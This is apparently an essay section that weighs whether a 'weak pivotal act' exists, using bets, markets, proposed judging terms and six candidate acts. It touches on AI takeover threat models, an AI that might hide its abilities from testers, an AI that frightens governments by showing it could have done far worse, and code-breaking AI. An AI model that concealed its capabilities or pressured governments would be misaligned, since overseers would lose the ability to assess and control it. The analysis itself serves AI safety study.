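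The author put the annual budgets of the NSA and the CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion, and argued that one of the richest billionaires could pay for such an organisation for years. The author had called an earlier version of the plan stupid, hoping others would improve it.

One reader objected that this was two plans, one for making a lot of money and one for saving the world with it. Many clever people are already trying to make money with AI, and the reader thought a rich donor or a government was a more likely source. The author agreed, and added that a donor could start without waiting for a mathematical AI. That reply concedes item 7's third condition, because the AI isn't needed to raise the money if a billionaire can pay for the organisation today. Arbital also lists making a billion dollars on the stock market as a non-pivotal event.

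The author suggested that once the organisation exists, the AI could also be used to attack the most widely used forms of cryptography, and perhaps to find unknown security holes. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make this look realistic. But an AI that can do this is hard to call passively safe, because criminals could use the same results.

Another reader warned that somebody would try to steal such a valuable system. The author replied that it would be kept in a shielded room with no internet connection, and that probably only a state could reach it. These precautions might be good security, but a passively safe system wouldn't need them.

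The author admitted having thought much less about how to stop the dangerous research, the step that would make the plan pivotal.

A different idea came up in a discussion of *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are* (Mayer, 2023): an AI frightens governments by showing that it could have done far worse, and then destroys itself. Someone replied that governments that had just seen an "almost AI takeover" would probably try to build their own AGI, believing they could do a better job. This person accepted that the act would be pivotal if it had the promised effect, but put the chance of that at probably less than 10%. The objection is about how governments behave, and other people can dispute the estimate. The AI in this plan also isn't weak, since its demonstration works only if it could have done much worse.

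### Bets and markets

Nobody seems to have offered a bet, a prize or a prediction market on whether weak pivotal acts exist, though several exist on related questions. For example, the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, announced prizes for arguments about AI that would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

Nobody could collect on a bet after the world ended, so Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan agreed that Caplan, the optimist, would pay first. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, he gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

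In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox describes a bet with Robin Hanson on whether the first AGI to dominate humans will derive from copies of human brains. The two agreed to settle it when non-biological general intelligence first controls the larger share of computing power. That may be hard to measure, but neither of them can choose a more convenient date later.

Yudkowsky's own market comes closest to item 7. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?*, on the play-money betting site Manifold, traders bet on a list of explanations that he wrote. Under option M, people get AI to do their "alignment homework" and this simply works, for example because the helping AI "doesn't need to be smart enough to be deadly". Under option O, early AI makes civilisation so much saner and better coordinated that people can solve alignment or slow AI down. Traders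 gave M a 13% chance at one point after July 2025 and 9% later, and gave O 5% both times.

These prices don't measure how likely a weak pivotal act is. They assume a good outcome, so someone who gives a good outcome a 20% chance and accepts the 9% should put the overall chance of M at less than 2%. M could also come true with a dangerous helper, since the harmless one is only an example. And an "okay" outcome has to achieve at least 20% of the value of the best attainable future, a threshold that one trader called "ridiculously, insanely high". Another trader predicted that people would argue about which explanation was right before any of them had come true.

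Play-money prices can also be frivolous. In a version of the market with user-submitted answers, traders at one point put "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz" at 14%. Krantz was one of the traders.

Option L is relevant to the bacteria case. In this option, present civilisation collapses before anyone builds powerful AGI, and a wiser one replaces it. Yudkowsky made an exception to his definition of "okay" so that this would count even if many people now alive died. So he was willing, at least for the market, to treat collapse as a possible route to a good future. Traders gave the option a probability of about 2%.

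### Terms fixed in advance

A fair test of item 7 would fix the definitions of its terms before the judges heard any proposed counterexample. They could then evaluate each one using experiments and forecasts, without waiting to see whether humanity survives.

The later conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky shows why the terms need to be settled first. Ngo suggested giving people at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks, and that a fair comparison would have people read about 1,000 Reddit arguments about inflation. They also discussed whether narrow AIs could write well-reviewed scientific papers. Yudkowsky had little faith in the review system, so his view didn't rule this out. Ngo found that reasonable, but said it made it harder to find tests on which they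 would make opposing predictions. Soares proposed identifying specific disagreements before worrying about bets.

Yudkowsky partly describes a counterexample in item 11. He says there is no known case where developers can train a safe level of ability in a safe environment, with millions of easily repeated practice runs, and then use that ability to save the world. Mathematics seems to meet the training conditions, since a simple program can check proofs with little computation, but the difficulty is using mathematical ability to save the world.

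The table gives one possible set of terms. The numbers are invented and only illustrate what people would have to agree on.

| Condition | Sample term |
|---|---|
| Safety | With no restrictions, and after retraining that costs up to 1% of its original training, the AI has less than a 1% chance of being able to kill ten million people or take over a large country |
| Effect | The act raises humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years by at least 20 percentage points, or gains at least ten years and comes with a plan for using them |
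| Baseline | With the tools of June 2022, $10 billion and five years, people would have less than a 10% chance of doing it |
| Detail | A written proposal describes what goes into the AI, what comes out, who does everything else, and how rivals would respond |
| Side effects | The act causes fewer than 100,000 expected deaths and no lasting collapse of industry |
| Judge | Each side chooses two people, those four choose a fifth, and a majority decides each condition separately |

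The safety condition is an inability argument, and the people who test it should know what the AI can do and what access it will have, but not that anyone hopes to save the world with it. Then they could not call the AI dangerous just because it would be useful. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a model trained on scientific papers began producing credible ideas about nanotechnology, it had probably gone "beyond the point of safe shallowness". He may be right, but the testers would have to reach that conclusion from the AI's abilities and access.

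A participant in the 2022 question thread argued that an AI able to disrupt other laboratories' plans should also be able to disrupt its own laboratory's plans. If so, candidate acts that work by defeating rivals' defences will generally fail the safety condition. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that works only with people's consent, such as a program that sorts inspection photographs.

Yudkowsky would probably think a 1% chance is too generous and doubt that testers could establish it for a system that might hide its abilities. Some of his critics would say that only extinction or a permanent loss of control should count, not ten million deaths.

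The effect condition takes the chance of success into account. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50%, and the AI that frightens governments would have a 10% chance of removing all of it. The gain is 5 points, so the act doesn't meet the condition. Arbital's examples of human enhancement show how much effects can vary within one kind of act. Making the best enhanced people significantly smarter than anyone alive would be pivotal. A widely used therapy that brought everybody up to an IQ of at least 120 would be borderline, and an expensive, unreliable gain of 5 IQ points would not count. One LessWrong user proposed using a weak AI to enhance researchers, for instance by reducing their need for sleep, so that they could build a friendly AGI before their competitors built any AGI. Two more working hours a day would help, but probably wouldn't raise the chance of survival by 20 points.

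People who favour Arbital's definition might want a threshold much higher than 20 points, while Christiano would presumably deny that any single threshold matters. The sample term is also stricter than item 7. An act that held off every rival for eighteen months would refute item 7 as Yudkowsky worded it, but would not meet the sample term. The judges should therefore record separately whether a candidate meets Yudkowsky's original one-year standard.

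A defender of item 7 might prefer today's tools as the baseline, which would exclude more candidates. The limits on money and time also matter, because without them a defender could argue that people can do almost anything given a century.

A proposed counterexample needs enough detail to be judged. Yudkowsky told Critch in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that nobody could tell whether Critch had a less frightening proposal "until you make a less vague one". In the conversation with Ngo, Soares offered to "beep" whenever somebody wasn't concrete enough, and a judge could do the same. But the proposer may leave the hard step to the AI, as long as they say what the AI must find and how someone could check the result. If some details would help an attacker, the proposer could show them to the judges privately.

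The person who proposed the bacteria would reject the limit on side effects, and item 7 contains no such limit. A candidate that failed only that condition would be a terrible plan, but it would still refute item 7 as Yudkowsky wrote it.

Finally, neither side may add a condition for judging a candidate after seeing it. They may add one for future candidates if they announce that the test has changed. If they want to bet, they can agree to pay when the judges give their verdict.

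### Six candidates

Nobody has run this test, so the results below are estimates based on what people know about each candidate.

| Candidate | Condition it fails | On the facts or by the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed theorem oracle | Effect | Facts. It may also fail the safety condition by the wording, if only its chamber makes it safe |
| Mathematical AI that pays for an intelligence organisation | Baseline, and safety if it has to break codes | Facts |
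| Persuasion by chatbot | Effect | Facts |
| Human researchers uploaded and run at high speed | Safety | Facts, though nobody has tested the prediction |
| Software repair | Effect | Facts |
| Help with verifying a treaty | Possibly effect or baseline | Undecided, and the wording could settle it |

The sealed oracle fails as a counterexample mainly because knowing that certain theorems are provable would not change the race between developers very much. If someone found a use for it that would change the race substantially, the wording of the safety condition would matter. That condition tests a system with every restriction removed, so an oracle that was dangerous outside its chamber would fail, while a narrow prover that could only prove theorems might pass.

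**Persuasion.** Yudkowsky's example of GPT-4 on Twitter is easier to judge now that researchers have measured how well chatbots persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, that compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. AI was more persuasive than every group, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000.

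Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that 43 debaters returned for one experiment and used a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, so its advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. In another experiment, AI and professional canvassers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised about 11 pence more per person.

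This is evidence against the idea that a fairly weak AI can do only what people can do. But shifting agreement on British policy questions by a few points, or raising a few pence for charity, is far from persuading the head of a rival laboratory to abandon a project worth billions. Rivals could also use the same chatbots to argue for carrying on. The candidate fails because the effect is too small, but it would be worth testing again if later experiments found a much larger one. It might then fail on safety, since an AI able to talk almost any leader into almost anything could do catastrophic harm.

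**Uploaded researchers.** In Arbital's version, the AI is not allowed to model human minds in any detail, but it can build and use molecular nanotechnology, and it understands an instruction to make a device that scans brains and runs them at high speed. The fifty uploaded researchers would not themselves stop anyone from building an AGI, so this candidate would fail the wording of item 7's second condition. It could still pass on effect under the sample term, which counts changes in probability. The main obstacle is the safety condition. Testers who knew only that the AI could design and build molecular machines would ask it to build harmful ones, and it probably could. This is the bridge premise applied to a single case, and a system that could build the scanner but no weapon would refute the premise in that case.

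**Software repair.** Repairing the world's software would close only one of several routes to catastrophe, so it would probably gain less than 20 points.

**Treaty verification** is the only candidate in the table without a clear failure. In MIRI's proposal for an international halt, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties don't trust each other, so a program that helped inspectors could matter a great deal.

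History gives some support to this. Carl Shulman, who joined part of the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, said that the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons had verification that worked. He said the treaty on biological weapons had none because the great powers didn't care much about those weapons. He thought governments might similarly sign an unenforced statement about AI safety and go on building AGI. Yudkowsky called that "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE".

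One participant in the 2022 thread listed obstacles to an agreement besides verification: AI brings large benefits, many competitors are building it, nobody knows where to draw the line, and there may be little time.

The verdict could depend on the threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 50% without a halt and 10% with one. Without the inspection program, there is a 10% chance of a halt that works, so the overall risk is 46%. If the program raised that chance to 35%, the risk would be 36%. This gain of 10 points fails under the sample term but would pass if the judges had asked for 10. To gain 20 points, the program would have to raise the chance of a halt from 10% to 60%. A candidate that falls between two reasonable thresholds fails because of where the wording sets the threshold, even though everyone may agree about what the candidate would achieve.

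Whether the case counts as a counterexample could also depend on the baseline. If the judges let inspectors use today's tools instead of those of June 2022, the inspectors might manage without the program.

### How the test could go wrong

The conditions might be so strict that nothing could meet them. If testers could spend as much on retraining as it costs to build a dangerous model from scratch, even an untrained network would fail the safety condition. The sample term therefore allows them only 1% of the original cost. A rule against any AI that could contribute to a catastrophe would also be too strict, because even a spreadsheet can help someone plan an attack.

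Honest mistakes can also make a test too strict. Suppose the judges have an 80% chance of being right about each of the five conditions that apply to a real counterexample, and their verdicts are independent. The counterexample would pass all five only about a third of the time. The judges should therefore publish their verdict on each condition, so that readers can see which one decided the result and how close it was.

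To check whether the terms make item 7 true by definition, people could first try the conditions on imaginary cases. The prover in the story of the aliens' bargain should pass unless someone could easily retrain it to do harm. If it fails for any other reason, the terms probably do make item 7 true by definition. An aligned superintelligence should fail the safety condition, because it would be dangerous with different goals.

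If the conditions for a counterexample are too loose, a rock might meet them. Arbital describes hypothetical arguments that someone could use a rock to smash a hostile superintelligence's casing, or that Google Maps could help researchers drive to work faster. If any gain were enough, a harmless new route planner that saved every alignment researcher five minutes a day would count as a weak pivotal act, and item 7 would be false for a reason that neither side cares about.

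Some candidates are too vague to judge. Option O in Yudkowsky's market, in which early AI makes civilisation much saner, could mean anything from better search engines to a program that advises every government. A supporter can imagine a version that works, and a defender of item 7 can imagine one that is useless or dangerous, without either saying what the AI would do. The judges should ask for details before counting such a proposal as another failed attempt to name a weak pivotal act.
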